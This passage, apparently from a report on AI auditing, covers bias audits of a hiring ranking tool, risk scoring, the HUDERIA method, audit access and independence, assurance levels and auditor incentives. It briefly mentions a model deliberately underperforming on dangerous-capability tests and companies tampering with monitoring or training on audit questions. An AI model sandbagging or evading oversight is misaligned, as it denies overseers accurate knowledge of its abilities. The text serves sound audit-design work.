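- the dates and places the records come from, which employers supplied them, and how many applicants each contributed
- which records the auditor left out, and why
- how any test data were made, including the code and the starting value of any random-number generator
- which outcome counts as selection, and the cut-offs that employers actually use
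- how applicants' sex and race were established, which groups the auditor combined or excluded, and which group served as the comparison
- the numbers who applied and were selected in each group, at each cut-off, including people with missing data
- the fairness measures, the statistical test, its presumption and its threshold, with the date on which the auditor chose them.

The choice of groups needs explaining even when the law prescribes it, because New York's list omits age, disability and pregnancy. The counts are the most useful to outsiders, because a journalist or a rejected applicant could use them to recalculate every impact ratio and its bounds without seeing anybody's application. Outsiders could not check whether the counts were true, since auditors usually rely on data from the company they are auditing. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators rerun a small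 random sample of audits in full, using the tool itself, which would require the employer to keep the version the auditor tested.

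## Judging harms that are hard to count

A New York bias audit contains an impact ratio for each racial group on the city's list, but nothing about a blind applicant who ran out of time on a questionnaire. Critics of auditing see a general tendency behind gaps like this. They argue that assessment favours harms that somebody can measure, even when other harms are worse. The argument has four steps:

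1. Auditors need criteria that they can defend if a client, a court or a regulator challenges their opinion.
2. Numbers meet that need better than judgements do.
3. Developers then work to improve the numbers.
4. Harms that have no number drop out of the assessment.

If all four steps hold, more auditing could make the unmeasured harms worse by drawing staff and money away from them.

### Why assessors reach for numbers

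In *The Audit Society*, a 1994 paper and later a book, the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor can't watch every operation in a hospital, so the hospital has to produce records, targets and internal controls that the auditor can inspect. Power argued that auditors check these controls more than the care itself, and that organisations reshape their work to produce the evidence auditors look for. Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, disputes the label but acknowledges that it has spread widely, from the social sciences to serious journalism.

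AI auditors want criteria of this kind. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, written by people who have carried out New York audits, calls for conditions that let auditors give an "unambiguous opinion" based on the evidence available during the audit. It also warns that auditors who lack standard practices could be held liable for false assurance.

However, a criterion can be definite without being numerical. An auditor can verify that the supermarket chain offers its questionnaire without a time limit, or that a manager answered every complaint in writing. The need for defensible criteria explains why auditors avoid vague questions, such as whether a tool respects people's dignity, but not why they would prefer a ratio to a document.

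In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Theodore Porter (1996) argues that experts adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders stop taking their word. He describes how leading American accountants argued in the 1920s and 1930s that accountancy was an art of interpretation and that the public should rely on their professional judgement. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standard categories, and the accountants largely lost the argument. The US Army Corps of Engineers likewise had to spell out how it compared the costs and benefits of dams after railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its figures. Companies that assess their own AI face much the same distrust, so they have good reason to publish numbers.

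### When companies work to the number

*Funny Numbers* (Porter, 2012) describes how nineteenth-century officials judged asylums partly by their cure rates. In Massachusetts, the rate for new patients briefly rose above 90%. Pliny Earle, who later ran another asylum in the state, found that one superintendent had achieved his unmatched results by counting cures as a share of the patients he discharged, which left out everyone who died. If 60 patients recovered, 10 left uncured and 30 died, this method would give a cure rate of 86% rather than 60%. Few asylums corrected their figures for relapses either. One of Earle's former patients had entered the asylum 59 times in 29 years and left it "recovered" 46 times.

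Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model similar behaviour among AI developers. In their model, a developer pays for auditability, such as documentation that customers can see, and for mitigation, which reduces harm. Customers buy only products that meet a fixed minimum of auditability. The developer stops at that minimum because going further would cost money and help enforcers find evidence. It then reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties make worthwhile.

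In one worked example, harm has a 60% chance of occurring without mitigation, and eliminating that risk would be best for society. If customers can't easily switch suppliers and nobody audits independently, the developer cuts the chance only to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding independent audits lowers it to zero. The researchers chose the values behind these percentages, so the example illustrates how a fully documented product could remain harmful but not how often this happens.

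Working to a number can be useful. For example, the vendors that responded to Gender Shades narrowed real gaps in their error rates. It becomes a problem when a company can improve the number without reducing the harm, as the asylum superintendent did.

### Which harms get left out

New York's audits cover race and sex but not disability or age. Disability fits the critics' argument well, because it includes many different conditions, each affecting few applicants, and people may not want to disclose it. But age is already a number, so it is easy to count. The city left it out because it took its categories from the EEO-1 report, where employers already counted race and sex. Assessment regimes therefore seem to favour what somebody already counts, rather than everything that can be counted. The city could add age by amending a list, but a ratio for disability would hide most of what matters.

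Technical standards also leave out rights for an institutional reason, which better measurement of dignity wouldn't remove. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the guidelines of the international and European standards bodies prohibit standards from addressing legal compliance, to avoid creating barriers to trade. Many people also doubt that these bodies have the democratic legitimacy to settle questions of rights. As a result, rights and ethics are "limited to non-normative technical reports", which contain no requirements. A developer can therefore get detailed instructions for some technical tests but only background information on dignity.

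Even when every harm has been measured, people may not consider the largest one the most important. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They had a language model play invented people, 20 for each group, who differed by race, gender identity or political ideology. Each persona chose between two actions in an everyday situation. The researchers measured each disparity as the gap between the groups that chose an action most and least often. In one case, every liberal persona completed the census online but only a quarter of the very conservative ones did, a gap of 75 percentage points. The researchers then showed 500 American adults pairs of cases, drawn from a set of 306, and asked which case in each pair deserved priority for a bias review.

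Larger gaps predicted higher priority only for political ideology, and the correlation was weak (0.26, where 1 is a perfect match). For race and gender identity, the correlations were close to zero (0.04 and 0.06). Participants gave more weight to what was at stake and to whether every persona in a group had made the same choice, which suggested stereotyping.

The size of a disparity may still matter. The researchers had already discarded cases with small or statistically insignificant gaps, so participants mostly compared large gaps with other large gaps, which tends to weaken a correlation. The study also gives little reason to replace the numbers with a vote. On pairs repeated to measure agreement, participants chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some accepted stereotypes they believed. One objected to a case in which male personas called caregivers more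 often than female ones, because women are "more attentive to children's needs". Alexander and colleagues conclude that such rankings should guide further investigation but shouldn't decide by themselves whether a disparity is harmful.

### What multiplication hides

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Engineers often multiply the two, but the Act doesn't specify this. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) found no method for calculating risk in the European Commission's documents, from its original impact assessment to its recent guidelines.

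Multiplication works well for frequent harms of one kind, such as breakdowns in a fleet of lorries. It works badly for harms that differ in kind. Suppose an airport uses face recognition to check a million passengers a year against a police list:

| | Wrongful detention (two nights) | Short delay (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers affected | 10 | 100,000 |
| Probability per passenger | 0.001% | 10% |
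| Severity points per person | 10,000 | 1 |
| **Total points a year** | **100,000** | **100,000** |

A risk register sorted by score would rank these harms equally only because somebody decided that two nights in a cell are as bad as 10,000 short delays. No measurement can settle the right figure, but the ranking depends on it. If an assessor set it at 1,000, the delays would rank higher, and at 100,000 the nights in a cell would.

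The total also doesn't show who suffers. Most delayed passengers will have forgotten the delay within a week, while a detained passenger might lose a job or miss a funeral. If the software confuses faces from one ethnic group more often, most of the ten people detained could belong to that group. And if a faster setting ended every delay but led to 20 detentions instead of 10, the total would still be 200,000 points.

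The airport also knows less about the rarer harm. In a trial with 100,000 passengers, it would expect 10,000 delays and one wrongful detention. More than a third of such trials would include no wrongful detentions, and the assessor would then estimate the harm from them as zero.

An assessor can also change the probability by redefining the event. Gasiola and colleagues point out that even "a 40% chance of rain" can mean several different things. At the airport, each passenger has a one in 100,000 chance of wrongful detention, but the airport is almost certain to detain somebody wrongly within the year. Gasiola and colleagues warn that if developers and deployers choose the method, they could practise "risk hacking" to get their systems into a lower risk class with lighter duties.

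Some catastrophic risks are as hard to quantify as unfairness, so a preference for countable harms can lead assessors to overlook them too. Nobody has the records of past cases needed to calculate how often an AI model will help someone release a dangerous pathogen. Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If 1,000 independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests in realistic conditions without a failure. An assessor who relied on counts might report offensive language, which turns up in ordinary samples, but omit the risk of a pathogen release.

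### Rights and priorities

Some legal scholars reject such calculations altogether because, as Gasiola and colleagues report, they consider it contradictory to measure the value of a fundamental right. On this view, the convenience of 100,000 passengers can't outweigh the liberty of the ten in the cells, and doubling the number of passengers would make no difference. This protects small groups, whose interests are usually outweighed when harms and benefits are added up.

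Regulators must still decide what to inspect first, and lawmakers what to prohibit. Gasiola and colleagues reply that the AI Act already weighs rights against the purposes of a system. Its ban on inferring emotions at work, for example, has medical and safety exceptions, although the intrusion may be just as great in those cases. Human-rights law often works similarly, letting governments limit many rights if the limits are necessary and proportionate, though the prohibition of torture has no exceptions.

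The two positions are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because setting priorities doesn't require a common unit. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach. A simple version would sort harms by gravity, then compare probabilities only among harms of similar gravity. The airport would deal with wrongful detention first and could not offset it with shorter queues. Inspecting a harm later doesn't make it lawful, and a regulator that followed this rule rigidly might never reach the delays, so it should reserve some time for minor harms that affect many people.

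*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing scores with scenarios. An assessor divides a general use, such as law enforcement, into specific ones, such as face recognition or the evaluation of evidence. For each, the assessor identifies which legal duties apply and which rights the system could damage. If rights conflict, the assessor weighs them by proportionality and revises the conclusion when new facts undermine it. A court could follow this reasoning, but Ferrigno and colleagues have so far provided only its foundations, not a working tool.

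### The case for numbers

Experts who ask for trust in their judgement often have an interest in the outcome. *book review trust in numbers* (2024), a blog post about Porter's history of quantification, describes a nineteenth-century example. Some insurance companies had collected premiums and then failed, so a British parliamentary committee asked actuaries how the government could tell whether a company was sound. Experienced actuaries from reputable companies insisted that no fixed procedure could do this, and that uniform rules might produce "uniform errors". They may have been right, but they were also asking the government to trust the industry it was investigating.

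Porter uses income tax to show what happens without fixed rules. If the authorities just asked people to contribute their fair share, taxpayers would emphasise their hardships and their other services to society. Taxpayers look for loopholes in detailed rules too, but those rules leave less room for excuses. A developer that only has to keep risks "acceptable" has the same room for excuses as a taxpayer who only has to pay a fair share.

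Uniform numbers also make comparison possible. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Corps of Engineers and another federal agency both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. They calculated the benefits by different methods, reached contradictory results, and fought openly for more than a decade. A supermarket choosing between two hiring tools would likewise be unable to compare their fairness if each developer had invented its own scale.

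Fixed thresholds also provide legal certainty, because a developer can find out before a sale what it must achieve. But the thresholds have to fit the use. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects videos for children with software that detects shoplifters. The filter should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it blocks many harmless videos. A shop may accept false alarms to catch most thieves, though customers stopped by its guards may object. A single accuracy threshold for both systems would make them easy to compare but would be nearly useless.

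Numbers are most valuable when they set minimum requirements and no explanation can excuse missing them. Somebody must then judge the harms that the numbers don't cover, in a way that others can check.

### Scales, experts and written reasons

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has published a method for such judgements. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is non-binding guidance for companies and public bodies. Assessors first collect facts about a system's setting, design and use, and consider whether AI is a suitable solution at all. They may then consult the people affected, before assessing each possible harm in detail and planning how to prevent or repair it. They judge each harm, for each affected group, on four variables:

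- **Scale:** how serious the harm would be, including for the people it would hurt most.
- **Scope:** how many people it would affect and for how long, and what share of a vulnerable group.
- **Reversibility:** how far people could return to their earlier situation, and with how much effort.
- **Probability:** how likely the harm is, according to data, qualitative judgement or both.

The first three variables together make up severity. At the airport, wrongful detention is grave, affects few people and is only partly reversible, because those detained cannot get back the two nights they lost. The delay is trivial, affects many people and is over in five minutes. Keeping the variables separate lets an assessor see this difference, which the equal totals hid.

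The Council of Europe lets each organisation decide how to combine the variables, for example with formulas, matrices or rules. This makes the method adaptable, but an organisation could easily bring back the old problem. If it rated gravity and numbers affected from 1 to 4 and multiplied them, detention for a few people and a delay for many would both score 4. A rule would work better, such as one that sends any harm with the highest gravity rating to a senior manager, however few people it affects. Each rating also needs an example, such as "serious: loses a chance of a job", or two assessors will use the same word for different things.

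If there are too few records to estimate a probability, an organisation can ask experts in a structured way. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again. This prevents the most senior person from swaying the others by speaking first. Some later methods also include questions whose answers the organisers already know, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. If five experts estimated that an airport's face recognition system would cause between 2 and 200 wrongful detentions per million passengers, the airport should report that range, because an average would hide how little they know. Experts in face recognition have no special authority on how bad a night in a cell is, so these methods are better for estimating probability than severity.

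One person has to make the final decision, and the record should name that person. It should also include the evidence, the rejected alternatives, the objections, and the findings that would change the decision. People can write reasons to justify what they already wanted to do, but a reviewer who reads 50 of these records will notice if a manager has called every harm reversible.

### A disabled applicant and the ranking tool

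Suppose the supermarket chain's ranking tool allows 20 minutes for its questionnaire. A blind woman applies for a job answering customers' calls. She uses a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud, and her time runs out with eight questions left. The tool ranks her lower because of the blanks, no recruiter opens her application, and she complains.

The problem would barely show up in the usual figures. About 80 of the chain's 40,000 applicants a year use screen readers. Even if New York's audits covered disability, an auditor could leave out a group this small. If a quarter of the 80 run out of time, that is 20 people, or 0.05% of all applicants, which would count as "rare" on a typical risk matrix.

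The chain pays 20 people who use screen readers to try the questionnaire. Five run out of time, compared with 1% of other applicants. Because the test is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, but everything in that range is far above 1%. The chain then records its decision using the Council of Europe's variables:

| | Judgement | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | Serious | Applicants lose a chance of a job for a reason unrelated to the work. They may have few other employers to try, and some of those use the same tool |
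| **Scope** | Few people, but a large share of the group | About 20 a year, or a quarter of applicants who use screen readers |
| **Reversibility** | Partly reversible | The chain can reopen an application while the job is vacant. Later, it can only offer another vacancy, and most applicants never learn what went wrong |
| **Probability** | High for this group | 5 of 20 in the test; it will keep happening while the limit remains |
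| **Decision** | Remove the limit for everyone by 1 June. Until then, recruiters read every application that ran out of time | A button to request extra time would be quicker to add, but applicants would have to reveal a disability to a possible employer |
| **Decided by** | J. Moreau, head of recruitment, 4 May | Will reconsider if a second test in September still finds a gap |

The temporary measure adds little work, because only about 420 applications a year, or eight a week, run out of time. The chain also couldn't lawfully dismiss the problem just because it harms only 20 people. EU law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled applicants unless the burden would be disproportionate.

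The decision would be harder if the developer showed that people who finish the questionnaire quickly also answer more calls per hour. Moreau would then have to decide whether the test measures speed at the job or at reading a screen, and could find out by giving the same applicants a short practice call. If the blind applicants handled the call as quickly as everyone else, the chain would have no good reason to keep the time limit.

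## Setting up an external audit

The supermarket chain based its decision about the time limit on a test that it had designed, paid for and interpreted. A blind applicant who distrusts the chain has little reason to accept the result. A well-planned external audit could give her a reason to trust it. Suppose the chain will renew its contract for the ranking tool only if the developer has the tool audited. The developer and the auditor must then agree on what to test, what access the auditor gets, how thorough the work will be, and what happens to the findings.

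### The claim and the criteria

An auditor needs a specific claim that could turn out to be false, because the claim that the tool "is fair" is too vague to test. One such claim is that, in version 4.2 as the chain uses it for store jobs, no more than 2% of shortlisted applicants would lose their place if an 18-month employment gap were added to their applications.

A narrow claim takes little work to check, but readers may take the result as a verdict on the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "abstraction error" and describes several forms of it. An auditor might examine the developer's best version while other customers use an older one. The chain might later switch on a filter, such as one for weekend availability, that was off during the audit. Two harmless parts of a tool may do harm when combined. A company can also protect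 its public product well but leave the underlying model easy to steal.

Before fixing the scope, the auditor could ask what the developer hopes to claim in its advertisements if the result is good. If the planned tests couldn't support that claim, the developer needs either a broader audit or a more modest claim.

The audit criteria can come from the law, a technical standard, the company's own promises or the auditor. Promises are easy to check, but the company may have promised little. A standard lets buyers compare tools, although Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough for frontier AI. An auditor's own criteria can cover new problems, but the company may object that it couldn't have known them in advance. A sensible compromise is to start with the law and the company's promises, let the auditor add to them, and have both sides sign the list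 before the first test, because a threshold dated after the first results is worth very little, as in a self-assessment.

The developer can also undermine good criteria by preparing for the exact test. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep the auditor's test questions or train on them. An auditor can hide distinctive "canary" data among the questions. If a later model reproduces that data, the developer probably trained on the test.

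### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from outside | How the tool scores applications that the auditor writes, such as pairs that differ only in an employment gap | Why it gives those scores, or whether the chain uses the same version and settings |
| The tool's internals | What drives a score, how the tool behaves without its safeguards, and whether the tested model matches the one in use | How recruiters use the scores, or what the developer knew about a fault |
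| Company records and staff | What happened to real applicants, which tests the developer abandoned, and whether staff follow the written procedures | Whether the tool behaves as the documents describe, if the auditor doesn't also test it |

Query access is the cheapest option and reveals few secrets. It would almost be enough to check the claim about employment gaps, as long as the auditor also confirmed which version the chain uses. Access to internals matters more for general-purpose models, partly because a model may deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and its answers alone may not reveal this.

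People who skip the interviews to save money often regret it. Kim and colleagues prepared separate questions for each group involved with a system, from its leaders to its users and the people it affects, and they compare the answers with the data, models and test results. For example, a recruiter might mention that nobody opens applications scoring below 70, which an auditor could not learn by querying the tool. An auditor with only query access also cannot support a conclusion that the developer has "robust risk management".

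Developers worry, some with good reason, that auditors will leak secrets. But companies already show sensitive records to possible buyers during mergers, using "clean teams" who see the secrets but take no part in decisions where they could misuse them. An auditor of the ranking tool could work at the chain's offices on its computers and take away only totals, which would also protect applicants' privacy. For more sensitive models, a secure enclave can run the auditor's tests without revealing the model to the auditor or the tests to the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, though Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems outside commercial use.

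If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference. The financial audit standards they cite are milder. An accountant who can't get enough evidence normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. An AI auditor's response should depend largely on whether the company offered an alternative. A developer that won't email its source code but lets the auditor read it on site has met the request. If it refuses both, the auditor should tell readers which conclusions the missing evidence affects.

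### What can compromise an auditor

An auditor whose fee is the same whatever the result may still depend on the developer's money, because the developer can hire another auditor next year. Evidence from other industries suggests that this dependence matters. In financial auditing, it is a warning sign when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could stay below these limits, because they have so few possible clients. They propose barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

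Earlier consulting work creates a separate problem. A firm that designed the developer's bias tests last year would be judging its own work, even if it no longer depended on the developer for income. Waiting periods help, but strict ones shrink an already small pool of experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that where a long wait isn't practical, a recent employee could answer narrow technical questions while someone else leads the audit.

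A financially independent auditor can still be useless to the public if the developer controls publication. The contract should set publication rights before anyone knows the results. It should let the developer correct factual errors and keep real secrets out of the public version, but give the auditor the right to publish a summary and to object if the developer misrepresents the findings.

The last threat is a newer one: auditors increasingly use AI, and an auditor's model may share the faults of the model under review. If the ranking tool misreads Polish job titles and the auditor checks the rankings with another copy of the same underlying model, that copy will probably misread the titles too, and a declaration of financial interests would not reveal the problem.

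### Grading an audit's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, published a protocol in September 2026 that treats independence as a matter of degree. It gives an audit three grades from 0 to 3:

- **Principal (P)** is about who controls the auditor. The grade is 0 for self-review, 1 for a second team in the same organisation, 2 for an outside firm that the audited company hires and pays, and 3 for an auditor that a third party appoints and pays.
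- **Substrate (S)** is about shared technology, such as the AI model, tools and hosting. An auditor that uses the same model and tools gets 0, and one with a different vendor's model and tools gets 2.
- **Evidence (E)** is about who could have altered the records. A system's own account of its actions gets 0, ordinary company logs get 1, and logs that nobody can change unnoticed get 2. Grade 3 also requires protection against records that were false from the start.

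The auditor lists the systems involved, maps who pays and controls whom, compares the technology on both sides, grades the records and tests the system. The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. If a company won't disclose which model it uses, S can't exceed 1. A named person then forms the opinion and reports it with the grades.

The argument for grading technology is mathematical. If a system and its auditor each miss a share *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

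*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If each reviewer misses 10% of faults (*p* = 10%), two reviewers both miss 1% of faults when their errors are independent and 10% when their errors are identical. Correlated errors also make adding reviewers less useful, because *n* reviewers are equivalent to only *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges. This implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which two reviewers would both miss about 5% of faults.

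The protocol is for AI agents, which act with little supervision. Ghanem and Al-Bander think that a conventional audit is enough for a model that only scores applications for a person to decide. So suppose the developer turns the ranking tool into an agent that interviews applicants by video, estimates their ages from their faces and books second interviews by itself. The AI Act could then require a notified body or allow internal control, depending on which standards the developer had applied. The grades might be:

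| Assessment | P | S | E | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control: the agent's builders check it with the same model, using ordinary logs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Internal control: a separate team uses another vendor's model and tools, with ordinary logs | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Notified body: uses another vendor's model and tools, with ordinary logs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Notified body: as above, with tamper-evident logs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

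Ghanem and Al-Bander give internal control a P of 1 and a notified body a P of 3, but their own definitions don't support these scores. Internal control can score 0 because it doesn't require a separate team, and a notified body scores 2 because the developer normally chooses and pays it. A 3 would fit the public authorities that assess biometric systems for the police. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs but doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident, so a notified body could get the same overall grade as a careful internal team.

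In one calculation by Ghanem and Al-Bander, an outside firm that uses the audited company's own model family catches and reports 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding. The figure for an internal team with independent technology and the best records is 51.6%. But these figures depend on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, including a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault it has found. At 10%, the internal team's figure would drop to 8.6%, slightly below the outside firm's. The calculation is a good reason to ask auditors which model they use, but it doesn't show that internal teams are better.

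The overall grade also omits a lot, so a reader should look at all three, although none of them shows whether the auditor asked the right questions.

### Finding someone competent

The ranking tool's auditor needs to know statistics, employment law and accessibility, and few people know all three. A lead auditor can hire specialists but should take responsibility for the whole opinion. Otherwise, each specialist may assume that somebody else checked the difficult part.

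The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. It covers impartiality, staff competence and the time an audit should take. The rules on time are useful because a certifier could otherwise win customers by offering audits too short to be thorough. But the certificate covers a company's policies and procedures for AI, not the quality of its tools.

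BSI, the UK's national standards body, presents the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI also certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, so it benefits from a stricter market. UKAS, which accredits certifiers in the UK, has been developing a scheme for those that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

A national authority in the EU can designate a notified body only if the body meets requirements on independence, competence, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity. Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* requires the authority to report which types of AI system the body may assess, and the European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to keep a public list of notified bodies. A developer should check that a body is on the list and that it may assess the developer's type of system, since a body that is competent in medical scanners may have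 no expertise in facial recognition.

That list may stay short for some time. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, says that designation can start only after further EU and national legislation, perhaps in early 2027. If so, these bodies would have less than two years to obtain designation and assess their customers' products before August 2028. Team-NB's members would welcome a later deadline, but the EU has also admitted that national arrangements are late.

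The UK has many more firms but no agreed way to tell which are good. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted at least 524 companies in the AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent auditors make up a relatively small part of that market. The roadmap promised a group to professionalise the field, a skills framework, guidance on what information auditors need, and an £11 million innovation fund.

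The group now exists. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, it has an initial term of one year, and its members include BSI, UKAS and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. A year after the roadmap, the code of ethics, skills framework and information guidance were all still in progress, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The field had no agreed competency framework and no professional body.

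Buyers therefore have to test auditors themselves. The developer could plant a known fault in a copy of the ranking tool and see which bidders find it. It should also ask who will do the audit, because that may not be the expert who came to the sales meeting.

### How thorough the audit should be

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers. A level describes how much confidence a reader can have in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an audit at a high level could still conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

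| Level | Time and access | What a reader can conclude | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, selected documents, a few interviews | The auditor found no glaring problem, assuming the company told the truth | Hidden systems; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Several months or more; partial access to internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | The auditor repeated some of the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sustained deception |
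| **AAL-3, high** | Several years; full access to all models, staff and processes, with continuous monitoring | The conclusion is very likely true, and the company has no large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous; several audit teams, tamper-evident hardware and logs, unannounced inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

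They roughly estimate that AAL-1 costs $300,000–600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible in 2027 with enough investment.

The levels are a proposal, and nobody has shown that an AAL-2 audit catches more faults in practice than an AAL-1. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and might gain from deeper audits. But the levels make it easy to spot the common abuse of drawing a conclusion about a whole company from three weeks of queries.

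The ranking tool hardly justifies years of monitoring, but its auditor could add individual checks from a higher level when they take little effort. At AAL-1, the auditor largely relies on the developer's word that the tested version is the one in use. Confirming this with the chain might take an hour, and without that check the rest of the audit could examine the wrong software.

### What the report must state

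After the audit, the developer might announce that "independent experts have confirmed that our tool is fair". This is an audit used as reassurance. It names no version, test or limit, so nobody could prove it wrong. The chain needs something more like this invented extract:

| Item | Auditor's entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4.2, as the chain used it for store jobs from January to June. Excludes warehouse jobs, the questionnaire and other customers |
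| Result | Adding an 18-month gap cost 36 of 2,000 shortlisted applicants (1.8%) their place. The limit is 2% |
| Uncertainty | The true share is probably between 1.3% and 2.5%, so the test doesn't establish that the tool meets the limit |
| Evidence refused | The developer withheld its tests of two abandoned versions and declined to show them on site. It may have chosen this version because it happened to pass |
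| Disagreement | The developer considers 18 months unrealistic and wanted to test six. The auditor kept 18 because both sides had signed that criterion before testing |
| Unresolved finding | Applicants with foreign job titles score lower. The cause is unknown, and the developer will investigate by 1 March |

The developer could truthfully advertise the second row alone. But a reader who also saw the third row would ask for a larger test, and one who saw the fourth would ask what happened to the abandoned versions. The auditor should also state the assurance level and explain the reasoning in enough detail that another auditor with the same access could repeat the main steps.

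Records need a statement of scope too, because an authentic record can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored public web pages and found that 298 had changed. In 294 cases the page's length stayed the same, so a record of lengths alone would have missed nearly every change, however securely it was stored. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want the auditor to state, for each important record, whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it left out.

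The developer's board should get the full report, and in some cases the regulator should too. A shorter public summary can leave out trade secrets but should keep all six rows in some form. Brundage and colleagues would let the developer publish the summary if the auditor attests that it is fair.

### After the report

Brundage and colleagues expect companies to fix some problems before audit results are published. This is good for applicants, but the public might see a clean report and never learn that the developer had missed a serious fault. The auditor should list the faults the developer fixed and retest each one instead of accepting the developer's word that it is fixed.

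The findings also go out of date. If the developer retrains the tool in July, the chain can infer little about version 4.3 from the result for version 4.2. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters, such as management, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would also trigger reviews, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level when a material change undermined it.

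There is no agreed definition of a material change in AI. If every small repair cancelled the certificate, developers would put off repairs. For the ranking tool, the contract could list a few triggers, such as retraining, a new type of job or a different cut-off score, and require the auditor to rerun only the affected tests. Rerunning the employment-gap test might take a day, and the developer would have to keep the old result off its website until then.

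## Who pays the auditor: evidence from other industries

If the ranking tool's developer can replace its auditor next year, the auditor has a reason to describe a serious fault as minor, or to stop looking before finding it. The auditor also has a reason to report honestly, because a false report could damage its reputation and make it liable for damages. Suppose the auditor earns a profit of €40,000 a year from the developer and would otherwise keep the client for five more years. If a critical report makes losing the client 50 percentage points more likely, it costs the auditor €100,000 on average. If a false clean report came to light, the auditor might lose €2 million in damages and other business. Honesty is then more profitable only if the chance of discovery is above 5%. For a hiring tool, the chance could easily be lower, because rejected applicants rarely have any evidence to compare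 with the audit.

Reputation can also encourage an auditor to be lenient, since the companies that buy audits may prefer one who is. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies. One charged the companies and the other charged investors, and their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better where a few large firms dominate the market, but recent American experience makes them doubt that it is enough without a regulator.

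### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have needed a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative to this arrangement.

A plant could not keep the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, many auditors had evidently not taken all the samples an audit required. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

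The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put 233 under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
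- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
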